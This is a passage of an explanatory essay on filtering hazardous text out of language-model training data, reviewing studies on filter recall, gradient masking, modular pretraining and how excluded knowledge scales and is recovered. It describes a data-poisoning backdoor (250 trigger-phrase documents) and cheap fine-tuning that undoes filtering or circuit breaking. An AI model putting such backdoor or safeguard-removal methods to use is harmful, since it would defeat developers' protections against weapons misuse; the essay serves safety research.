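r > 1 − n/H

Suppose H, the amount of hazardous text before filtering, is 150 million tokens. A filter with a recall of 98 per cent misses 3 million of them, as much text as twelve long textbooks of 250,000 tokens (nearly 190,000 words) each. To leave less than one textbook, the filter needs a recall above 99.8 per cent.

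The filter may miss at most n/H of the target material, and this limit shrinks in proportion to n. In the table, H stays at 150 million, and sample efficiency rises tenfold from each row to the next.

| Tokens the model needs (n) | Equivalent in textbooks | Recall required |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 120 | over 80% |
| 3 million | 12 | over 98% |
| 300,000 | 1.2 | over 99.8% |
| 30,000 | 0.12 | over 99.98% |

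To raise recall from 98 to 99.8 per cent, the developer has to find nine-tenths of the text that the old filter missed, which is also the hardest to recognise. If the corpus grows tenfold with the same mix of text, the required recall rises by just as much, because H grows tenfold too.

### Why the residue differs from a shelf of textbooks

The formula treats every token of target text as equally instructive. But a textbook covers its subject in a sensible order and works through examples, while the residue might consist of a paragraph in a news report, an aside on a forum and a page of someone's thesis. Much of it will repeat the same few basic facts and leave out most of the others. Three million tokens of such text probably teach a model less than twelve textbooks would.

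The residue is also more dangerous than the formula suggests because a filter doesn't miss text at random. Suppose that 145 million of the 150 million target tokens are in scientific papers and the other 5 million are in lecture notes. A filter that catches 99.9 per cent of the tokens in the papers but only 43 per cent of those in the notes has an overall recall of 98 per cent. About 95 per cent of its residue is lecture notes, which may include some almost complete courses.

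A filter that misses a page on one website will usually miss copies of it on others, and repetition makes the model more likely to memorise the page. Developers can reduce this risk by removing duplicates, as Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes for a new open-weight model. Rathi and Radford point out that even single tokens can differ in how much they influence a model. Most filters, however, judge whole documents.

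The developer also doesn't know n in advance. The best way to estimate it is to train a model on filtered text, then give it target text and see how quickly it catches up.

### A filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues did this with a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. They measured the model's knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons. They used the 24,453 scientific papers that come with the test as examples of the target domain.

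The researchers used a language model to extract specialist terms from these papers and kept 6,178 of them as a keyword list. The stricter of two filters removed every document containing two or more of the terms. The milder one passed those documents to a classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to select which ones to remove. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

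On test documents, the keyword list had a recall of 98 per cent and a precision of 44 to 58 per cent, depending on the test set. The recall is weak evidence of how well the list works on ordinary web pages. Most of the target documents in the test were papers from the collection, or versions that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The rest were web pages that the researchers had chosen from those the keyword list had already flagged, so the list was almost certain to catch them.

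The amount of target text in the corpus is also uncertain. The keyword list flagged 8.42 per cent of the web documents, but in a separate run the classifier rated only 0.94 per cent of documents as more likely than not to be on target. If those documents were of average length, they contained about 4.7 billion tokens, roughly 30 times the H in the invented example. Some were surely false alarms, but if the estimate is roughly right, a recall of 98 per cent would have left tens of millions of target tokens in the corpus.

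Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a final stage, on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and questions with answers. Both filtered models in the table used the strict option for the web text. In the final stage, the "strong" filter used the strict option again and removed 9.36 per cent of documents, while the "weak" filter used the classifier and removed 4.96 per cent.

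| Model | Biology proxy, multiple choice | Biology proxy, answers scored separately | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Random guessing scores about 25 per cent on both biology tests. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, filtering removed nearly all of their advantage over guessing. On ordinary multiple choice, the filtered models kept half or slightly more of that advantage.

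Some of what remained was probably skill at taking tests. On the full WMDP-Bio test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, but weaker clues may have remained. In another experiment, they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents. This often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the documents taught them to use such clues.

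Filtering did little harm to general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, which asks the model to predict the last word of a passage. In their summary of *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers write that this result made them think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. If so, many developers could catch more hazardous material just by accepting more false alarms.

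### How much text it took to teach the filtered model

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on the whole collection of papers, including those behind the test questions. Training made two passes over about 150 million distinct tokens, for a total of 305 million. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. For comparison, the researchers tested circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but fine-tuning the filtered models on the same articles did not teach them anything about the target domain.

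For these models, then, n was more than 150 million tokens if the goal is to match the unfiltered model in two ordinary training passes. This would explain why even the tens of millions of tokens that the filter missed had so little effect.

A different training method could give a much lower figure, since more passes, ensembles or synthetic text might help a model learn more from the same papers. Earlier studies cited by Shilov and colleagues also suggest that models learn more from target text during pretraining than during fine-tuning. If so, the experiment overstates how much stray text a model can safely be trained on. The unfiltered model was also weak by current standards, because the researchers stopped once it passed 50 per cent on the full biology test.

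The *Deep Ignorance* team hopes that filtering will be enough against people who have little data, but doesn't expect it to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. The fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, whereas creating the WMDP papers and tests, which also cover subjects other than biology, cost over $200,000. If collecting suitable text is the main obstacle for an attacker, a tenfold gain in sample efficiency would remove much of that obstacle. Filtering also didn't stop the models from using hazardous material when it was in the prompt.

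Results from one kind of model may not apply to another. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that a model of biological sequences quickly regained knowledge its developers had withheld.

### Filtering at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues tested Anthropic's filter for weapons information on a model they describe only as medium-sized. The filter reduced the model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Since guessing gives 25 per cent, the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. The filter caused no significant drop on tests of prose, code, general knowledge, natural science or mathematics.

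The two-thirds that remained could come from text the filter missed, what the model worked out from ordinary chemistry and biology, or the high threshold the researchers set to protect useful science. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

It does show that recall is hard to measure. The researchers had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless ones. Their best classifier scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and the smaller one they chose scored 0.94. An F1 of 0.94 could mean a recall of 90 per cent or of 99.8 per cent, depending on precision. In the invented example, the lower recall would leave sixty textbooks in the training data and the higher would leave about one.

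The scores also did not predict which filter would work best in training. A filter that added the higher-scoring classifier as a second step slightly increased the model's accuracy on the harmful questions. The researchers suspect that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. They also read a sample of flagged documents and found them harmful. This check can reveal only false alarms, since finding misses requires reading documents the filter let through.

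Not every developer filters training data by hazardous subject. Reflection AI removed personal data and adult content from the training text of its 501-billion-parameter model, Beam. The company plans to use detection tailored to individual harms for future models. Beam correctly answered 52 per cent of the text-only questions on a test of laboratory virology on which human experts scored 21.1 per cent.

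### Confining what the filter misses

Shilov and colleagues assume that some target text will always get through the filter. Their method, selective gradient masking, is a form of gradient routing that steers what the model learns from such text into parameters the developer can delete.

The developer first reserves a small part of the network for the target domain. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with attention heads and a layer of hidden units that processes each token separately. In their larger experiment, the researchers reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every block.

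The developer then divides the training text into target text, retained text and text with no label. The first two groups contain only documents whose classification is fairly certain. Each group has its own rule:

| Text | Parameters used to make predictions | Parameters that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | All | Removable ones only |
| Labelled as retained | All except the removable ones | Permanent ones only |
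| Unlabelled | All | All |

The first rule stops known target text from changing the permanent parameters. The second trains the model to handle ordinary text without the removable parameters, so the model suffers little damage when the developer sets them to zero after training.

Target text that the classifier missed is in the unlabelled group, so training on it can change any parameter. But the removable parameters have already learned from the labelled target text and help the model predict similar text, so much of the adjustment from a missed document goes to them. They then contribute more to predicting such text and receive even more of the adjustment from the next missed document.

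To check this explanation, Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly unlabelled documents would change each part of the network, relative to the size of its parameters. Target text mainly affected the removable part, and retained text the permanent part. But target text affected the permanent part almost as strongly as retained text did. The researchers conclude that the direction of the changes probably matters as well as their size.

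Their first experiment trained a 64-million-parameter model on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target domain. The researchers knew the language of every story, so they could choose what share of the Spanish ones to leave unlabelled. The model's Spanish improved quickly under ordinary filtering once even a few stories got through, but much more slowly under masking as the unlabelled share rose.

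When 1 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, the masked model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained with a perfect filter. Its English was somewhat worse, about as good as the ordinary filtered model's had been 80 per cent of the way through training. When 20 per cent was unlabelled, the masked model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000.

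The researchers call this ratio leakage, and here it is about 0.7 per cent. It stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent for undiscovered shares of up to 40 per cent, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If λ is the leakage, the condition for exclusion becomes

λH(1 − r) < n

In the invented example, a leakage of 2 per cent would make the 3 million tokens of residue equivalent to 60,000 tokens, about a quarter of a textbook. A recall of 92 per cent would be enough to keep this equivalent below one textbook.

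That is probably too optimistic for a real filter. The unlabelled Spanish stories were selected at random, so they closely resembled the labelled ones, and training on the labelled stories had prepared the removable parameters well for them. A real classifier tends to miss text that looks different from what it catches, and such text may change the permanent parameters more.

The second experiment was a better test of this because its labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with biology as the target domain. They compared masking against two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For biology, the compute slowdown was roughly 20 to 25 times with the filters and about 100 times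 with masking. On the related sciences, masking did less damage than the strict filter but more than the weak one.

On general knowledge, masking was equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about 6 per cent less computation (another part of the analysis gives 5 per cent). The loss was larger relative to filtering, because the filtered models were trained on additional general text in place of what the filter had removed. With the weak filter, this extra text was equivalent to about 10 per cent more computation, so a developer switching from that filter to masking would lose the equivalent of about 14 per cent of computation.

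Masking also made the missing biology no harder to restore than strict filtering did. After either one, the model needed fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology to match the unfiltered model's loss. The model trained with the weak filter needed 85 million, and a model whose knowledge had been suppressed after training needed only 13 million.

These models are tiny, and Beam has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the larger one. Biology also made up 3.7 per cent of the Wikipedia text, probably far more than a weapons-related subject would in a web corpus, so there was plenty of text to train the removable parameters on. The researchers measured only loss, because the models were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge to be very informative.

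### Planting a behaviour and teaching a subject

Very little text can be enough to train a simple behaviour into a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a few hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

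At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' corpus. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller sizes made little difference. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the researchers varied the amount of clean data a hundredfold.

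This supports defining n as an absolute number of tokens instead of a share of the corpus, since a developer can't rely on a larger corpus to dilute what a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues infer from the result that larger models need more accurate classifiers. That follows even if n stays constant, because larger models usually train on larger corpora. The experiment provides no evidence that n falls as models grow, since the number of documents needed was about the same at every size.

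The figure of 420,000 tokens is also a poor estimate of how much text a model needs to learn a subject. The poisoned documents all trained the model on one association, between a phrase and gibberish. Nothing else in the corpus contradicted it, and learning it required no understanding. A subject consists of thousands of facts and the connections between them, and it is an open question how many times a model must see even one fact. An attacker can also design every poisoned document to reinforce the same association, whereas stray target text wasn't written to train a model.

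Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more data. Anthropic notes in its account of the study that behaviours such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety training were harder to plant in earlier work. *Deep Ignorance* draws a similar distinction to explain why filtering seems to work for scientific knowledge but not for toxic language. It suggests that a model can learn a tendency such as rudeness without precise information, whereas scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents that a filter can remove.

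The poisoning result is more relevant when the hazard is a single page of instructions. If a filter misses several hundred copies of that page, the model trains on the same text repeatedly, much as models did with the poisoned documents. It might then be able to reproduce the page, even if the filter missed far too little other material to teach the subject.

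## Whether exclusion weakens as models grow

In experiments so far, on models with up to 5 billion parameters, exclusion has become more effective as models grow. Removing a subject from the training text sets a large model back more than a small one, compared with what each would have learned from the full text. If larger models could pick up the subject from the little text a filter misses, the setback should shrink as models grow. But these experiments measure the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, which can widen even while the filtered models become more capable. The largest models are also only about five times as sample-efficient as the smallest, a small range next to the 100,000-fold gap between models and people.

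### Removing medicine

Rathi and Radford couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous skills, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, each on the compute-optimal amount of text from a collection of educational web pages.

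The researchers labelled individual tokens using a tool that breaks down the internal activity of an existing language model into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of 600 medical features. Neighbouring tokens also counted if they activated at least one, so that the label covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Labelling the whole corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample and trained a small classifier on it.

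At the largest model size, the compute slowdown was about 30-fold from filtering whole documents and about 7,000-fold from removing individual tokens. Both figures rose with model size. The token filter probably did so much better because medical remarks are scattered widely. About 77 per cent of documents contained at least one token classified as medical, but the document filter flagged only 18 per cent. About half the tokens in the flagged documents weren't medical, so the document filter also discarded a lot of harmless text.

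Filtering tokens directly interferes with the predictions that the loss measures, so Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on questions. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. When the models answered health questions in their own words, the token-filtered ones were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. For example, one token-filtered model answered that adults get botulism from bullying, peer pressure and social media. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology but had no noticeable effect on subjects less related to medicine.

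### How to calculate a compute slowdown

The calculation starts with unfiltered models of several sizes. Rathi and Radford plot each model's loss on medical text against the computation used to train it, with both axes logarithmic, and join the points with straight lines. They then find the point on this plot that has the same medical loss as a filtered model. This shows how much computation an unfiltered model would have needed to reach that loss. The slowdown is the filtered model's computation divided by this amount. (The formula in their appendix has the ratio the other way up.)

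In compute-optimal training, computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a 30-fold slowdown means that the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters does no better on medical text than an unfiltered one with about 330 million. For a 7,000-fold slowdown, the equivalent unfiltered model would have only about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series has 61 million, so the 7,000-fold figure depends on extending the plot well below that size and is much less certain than the 30-fold figure.

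The plot can also show why the slowdown rises. Suppose that the medical loss is aC^(−α) for unfiltered models and bC^(−β) for filtered ones, where C is the computation used in training. If we set the two losses equal and solve for the ratio of the two amounts of computation, the slowdown is

S = (b/a)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α)

Rathi and Radford found that filtering makes the exponent smaller. Because β is less than α, the slowdown keeps rising with computation for as long as both power laws hold. But the computation an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered one, C/S, also rises, in proportion to C^(β/α). If β were half of α, a hundredfold increase in computation would raise the slowdown tenfold, and the filtered model would improve as much as an unfiltered model does with ten times the computation.

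### Bad labels and strict filters

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. Rathi and Radford tested the effect of such errors by flipping labels at random, so that some medical tokens got through and some harmless ones were filtered out. They then trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further increases had less and less effect. This suggests that a model learns most from the first medical text that gets through. If so, the last few improvements to a filter are the most valuable. However, a real classifier's errors are not random, as these were.

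A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removal, so that the filter removes more text. In another test, with models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filters gave a better combination of weak medical ability and strong general ability once the models were large enough, though they also made the models somewhat worse at everything. The improvement with size fits Rathi and Radford's expectation that a large model can learn the domain the developer wants to keep from the text that a strict filter leaves.

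Suppose such a filter leaves 40 per cent of the biology text and 0.1 per cent of the medical text. A model that learns twice as much from each token gains in both subjects, but it will become competent in biology long before medicine. At first, greater sample efficiency therefore helps a developer who wants the model to know biology but not medicine. It becomes a problem once 0.1 per cent of the medical text is enough to learn medicine.

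Filtering must also start early in training. It was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it 40 per cent of the way through.

### A wider range of sizes

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their target domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for a company's private code. Each domain made up 0.25 per cent of the training text, a much smaller share than medicine had in the other study. A hazardous subject's share would also be much smaller.

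The researchers mainly wanted to test a form of gradient routing, related to selective gradient masking, that lets a developer switch subjects on and off in a single model. Each block of the network has a large core layer and four small modules, one for each target domain. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module make the predictions together. This training always changes the module but changes the core only half the time. When the model trains on general text, a randomly chosen module joins the core in a fifth of the batches, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules.

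After training, the developer can switch off any combination of modules, so one training run with four modules yields 16 versions of the model. Approved biologists could use a version with the virology module while everyone else used one without it.

Roland and colleagues measure success with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model of the same size needs to reach the filtered model's loss. A ratio of 0.5 is like a slowdown of 2. These figures aren't directly comparable with Rathi and Radford's, because Rathi and Radford compare finished models of different sizes rather than different points in one training run.

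The researchers compared models of different sizes, keeping virology and excluding the other three subjects. As the models grew, the compute ratio on the excluded subjects fell, while general performance stayed close to that of the unfiltered model. Ordinary filtering and the modules both showed this pattern, with closely matching results. The evidence is weaker at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, the largest sizes, because the researchers trained each of those models only once.

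They also tested models with 400 million parameters after hiding half of the labels. An ordinary filter then left half of the target text in the corpus, about 10 million tokens per subject. The filtered model's compute ratio on those subjects was 0.85, where lower is better, so removing half of the text was equivalent to losing only 15 per cent of its training. The model with modules scored 0.60, probably because much of what it learned from the unlabelled text went into the modules. Its general performance was slightly worse, at 0.96 against 0.99. On the target subjects, both methods slowed learning only modestly, by factors of 1.2 and 1.7.

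### Why the gap widens

Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general. A small model gets better at predicting nuclear physics papers when it learns grammar, and it can learn grammar from any text. A large model has already learned most of this, so more of its further improvement comes from facts and terms specific to physics. A filtered model can't learn these from general text, so it falls further behind an unfiltered model as both grow.

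They present this as speculation, but a few example sentences support it. When they removed nuclear physics from a model, its predictions became much worse for words such as "fission" and "scission" but hardly changed for ordinary words.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, and withheld viral proteins from some of the models. One test compared the models' rankings of how mutations would affect a protein with laboratory measurements. From the smallest models to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and 0.071 in the filtered ones.

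The gap widened, but the largest filtered model was still better at predicting viral mutations than the smallest one. The models couldn't have learned much of this from stray viral sequences, because the researchers identified viruses using a biological database rather than an error-prone text classifier. The improvement probably came from features that viral proteins share with other proteins.

For a developer, this absolute improvement matters more than the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. A filtered model is dangerous if it can help someone make a weapon, even if an unfiltered model of the same size would help far more. Neither the slowdown nor the compute ratio shows whether a filtered model can give that help.

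### How much text closes the gap

Another way to test exclusion is to fine-tune a filtered model on the missing subject and measure how much text it needs to match the unfiltered model. If larger models need less, exclusion becomes easier to undo as models grow.

Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning as a proportion of their original training. But their larger models also trained on more text, so the proportion could have fallen even if the number of fine-tuning tokens stayed the same or rose.

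Roland and colleagues instead gave every model the same sample, about half a million tokens on each excluded subject. Larger models recovered less of what they were missing. The researchers expected this, because the sample shrank relative to the training text as models grew. It equalled about 22 per cent of the text on that subject in the unfiltered model's training data at the smallest size, and about 0.2 per cent at the largest. A fixed sample is still a realistic test of what someone could do with a few textbooks. But to tell whether larger models learn more from the same textbooks, we would need to know how good they became at the subject, not only how far they remained behind the unfiltered models.

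Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, directly report how many tokens a filtered model needs to learn the missing subject. They filtered medical documents out of the training data for models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered models did. They also tested a method that actively suppresses the subject by following every 50 ordinary training steps with one that increases the model's loss on some of the removed documents.

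| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 |

With the document filter, larger models needed slightly less text, as we would expect if greater sample efficiency were weakening exclusion. With the token filter they needed more, though the last increase may be due to a stricter filter used only at the largest size. Suppression made the amount needed grow much faster. As a share of the original training text, however, the amount fell with both filters, even though larger models needed more text with the token filter, so a falling share isn't good evidence that exclusion is weakening.

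A hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 words, less than one textbook. But the model didn't necessarily learn medicine from so little text. The unfiltered models hadn't been fine-tuned on medical papers, so the filtered models could catch up partly by learning how such papers are written. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models still didn't match the unfiltered one on biology questions after two passes over about 150 million tokens. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also much larger, but the choice of test probably explains much of the difference.

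Maiwald and colleagues expected larger protein models to need fewer tokens to recover. The larger models learned faster from each fine-tuning step, but they had a bigger gap to close, and the researchers conclude that these models needed more tokens overall. This seems right for smaller models, since the number of tokens needed for one group of viral proteins rose roughly two- to fourfold between 150 million and 650 million parameters.

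The result is less clear at the top of the range, where the number of tokens needed to recover may have risen or fallen. On the same proteins, the 650-million-parameter model needed between 4.1 and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations to recover, and the 3-billion-parameter model needed between 14 and 24 × 10¹⁸. The larger model uses 4.1 times as much computation per token, so it needed between 0.7 and 1.4 times as many tokens. Even the most expensive recovery cost less than $80 in computing time.

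### Scale and better algorithms

These studies vary sample efficiency only by making models larger, which doesn't change it much. The models in Roland and colleagues' experiments span a hundredfold range of sizes. By the refitted Chinchilla law, making a compute-optimal model a hundred times larger reduces the text it needs to reach a given loss by a factor of about five. For the thirtyfold range in Rathi and Radford's experiments, the factor is about 4.5.

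In both studies, larger models were trained on proportionally more text. Rathi and Radford's largest model was therefore trained on about 30 times as much stray medical text as the smallest, yet the gap still widened. This is good evidence for exclusion under present methods.

A better algorithm could let a model learn more from each token, even if the corpus and filter stayed the same. A filter with 98 per cent recall leaves a fiftieth of the target text in the corpus. If the new algorithm had a data multiplier of 50 that applied fully to the remaining text, a filtered model could learn as much about the subject as an unfiltered model does today. The compute slowdown might not change, because the unfiltered model in the comparison would use the new algorithm too.

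It isn't clear that a data multiplier would apply fully to stray text. Roland and colleagues trained their models on each text once, but the Slowrun recipe makes up to 960 passes over its data, including any stray documents, so a model could learn much more from them. However, data-saving recipes also use strong weight decay, which tends to erase details that appear on only one page. Such a recipe might therefore improve a model's general ability more than its knowledge of a rare subject.

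A shortage of text could also make strict filters more damaging to a model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove low-quality text and concludes that using no filter can work best when text is limited and computation is plentiful. If a model can learn even from text that developers now discard as poor, it loses more when a hazard filter removes good text by mistake. That would weaken the case for lowering the threshold, although the study didn't test hazard filters.

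### Experience with larger models

Anthropic investigated excluding material on chemical and biological weapons from training data and decided it wasn't the right approach. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at the company, explained why on X in 2026. Removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do, and removing more had mixed results. Wei thought further progress would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. He thought filtering might still suit subjects with few legitimate uses. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic relies instead on classifiers that block dangerous exchanges.

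This is compatible with the earlier results from Chen and colleagues, whose filter removed a third of a model's advantage over guessing on questions about weapons. A developer could reasonably consider that reduction too small to rely on.

Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that Wei's account left important questions unanswered. He asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and how thorough the filtering was. He also asked whether the tests used textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts, and how much knowledge of related subjects the models lost.

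O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. His team found that adding extra general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He suggested training a separate model on the removed text for registered scientists, so that the general model could do without it. The modules in Roland and colleagues' study do much the same thing with less compute.

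As with the filter that Chen and colleagues tested, it is hard to tell whether the filter left in enough target text for the models to learn from, or whether the models inferred the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

Casper and colleagues conclude from earlier research that filtering works better for entire fields of science than for niche topics. Weapons research is a small part of several fields, so filtering it may not produce the large slowdowns seen for medicine, which is a large field. They also report that an attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective. But developers often don't disclose how much text they removed, which makes it hard to compare this attempt with successful ones.

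### Where the trend might reverse

Rathi and Radford think the trend could reverse in a U-shaped curve, with very capable models eventually learning dangerous skills from the few samples that get through. They think filtering would still be useful after that, partly because a model that knew little about a subject would have to reason about it at length, which would make misuse easier to detect. In autumn 2026, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers predicted that aggressive filtering would work for a time but fail as models improved. Neither prediction includes a timeline.

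The trend reverses when β exceeds α in the formula for compute slowdown, and filtered models then improve faster with computation than unfiltered ones. None of these studies found such a reversal, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 320 times as many parameters as the largest model in them. Rathi and Radford call for studies of models with more than 7 billion parameters. According to O'Brien, the research groups EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to study how filtering scales but lacked the computing power, and hoped to do it in 2026.

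The slowdown caused by filtering might also shrink too late to serve as a warning, because a filtered model could become dangerous while still far behind an unfiltered one. A more direct test would leave known numbers of target documents in the corpus and measure how many a model of each size needs to reach a fixed score on the subject. If that number falls as models grow, larger models are learning the subject from less text. Even if it stayed constant, exclusion wouldn't necessarily be safe, because larger models usually train on larger corpora, which contain more documents that the filter missed.

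Researchers could test a better algorithm without a large model. They could hide 50 documents about an invented subject in a corpus of 100 million tokens, then train one model with a standard recipe and others with the Slowrun recipe. If only the Slowrun models could answer questions about the subject, the filter's margin for error would have shrunk without a larger corpus.

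## Learning a subject from one book

Someone who has studied a textbook well can find things in it, remember most of it with the book closed, and solve problems it doesn't answer. Language models are good at finding things when the book is in the prompt. To make a model remember a text, researchers usually have to train it on hundreds of times the text's length in material, though a model can write this material. There is much less evidence that a model also gains the skill a textbook teaches.

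### With the book in the prompt

In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues introduced a test called Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model translates between English and Kalamang, an Indonesian language. The prompt contains a Kalamang grammar, a word list and some translated sentences. Kalamang has almost no presence on the web, so pretraining data contains next to none of it, and a model must get nearly all its information about the language from the prompt.

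The human comparison in this test is weak. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) points out that the human translator may have learned from the test sentences while translating them. When Google's Gemini team later used the benchmark, the human translator wasn't fluent in Kalamang but rated both the model's translations and their own. The test also had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction.

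Aycock and colleagues tested which parts of the book a model learns from by giving the translated examples and the grammatical explanations separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fairly cheap model from 2024. They scored the model's translations from 0 to 100 by counting the words and letter sequences shared with a correct translation.

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
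|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole grammar book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Separate word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five examples for each word to translate | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but they worked as well as the whole book for translating into English. For translating from English, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher. Cleaning up the examples and adding word-by-word glosses raised their score to 33.7, which removed most of that lead.

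The explanations roughly doubled the score when the model had nothing else, but a plain word list did at least as well with a ninth of the text. Across the prompts, the score closely followed the share of the test vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. The model had probably picked up Kalamang words from the explanations without learning much grammar.

Models can use grammar if the task calls for it. When Gemini had to tell a correct Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one, it did best with the examples plus a long list of the language's features, such as its word order. It scored up to 3 points higher than with the examples alone and up to 8 points higher than with the whole book. The book's author wrote it for linguists, not learners, which may partly explain why it helped less, and a current model might get more out of it. Aycock and colleagues note that people usually learn this kind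 of task better from examples with explanations, and tentatively suggest that models differ from people in this respect.

Later studies have used a shorter extract of about 50,000 tokens. *Cartridges* (2025), which uses the extract to test compact ways of storing long texts, lists its contents as an overview chapter, a table of the smallest meaningful parts of words, and the full word list. A good score with this extract would be even weaker evidence that a model can learn from explanations.

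A model trained on filtered data can still use a text in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers its filtering was meant to keep out of training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a multiple-choice question about each abstract, and the models answered every question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

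The researchers deliberately asked for easy questions, which an expert could answer from memory and a non-expert would find trivial after reading the abstract. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can look up an answer in an abstract, but not that it can learn virology from a textbook. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, prevented even this lookup. None of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning on the papers with an abstract in the prompt.

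### Why training on the book alone teaches little

Training on a small text works much worse than putting it in the prompt. In *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), Yang, Band and colleagues tried to teach Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 the contents of 265 articles and short books, which total 1.3 million tokens, or about ten textbooks of 100,000 words. The model correctly answered 39.5 per cent of multiple-choice questions about them before training on the texts themselves, and slightly fewer afterwards. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

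The researchers offer two explanations: heavy training on a narrow set of texts may damage the model's general command of English, and the texts present each fact in too few ways. For example, a model trained on a sentence naming a report's author may be unable to identify the report from the author's name, which researchers call the reversal curse. Yang, Band and colleagues cite work suggesting that a model needs to see a fact presented in hundreds or thousands of different ways to learn it, though the number needed for any particular fact is unknown.

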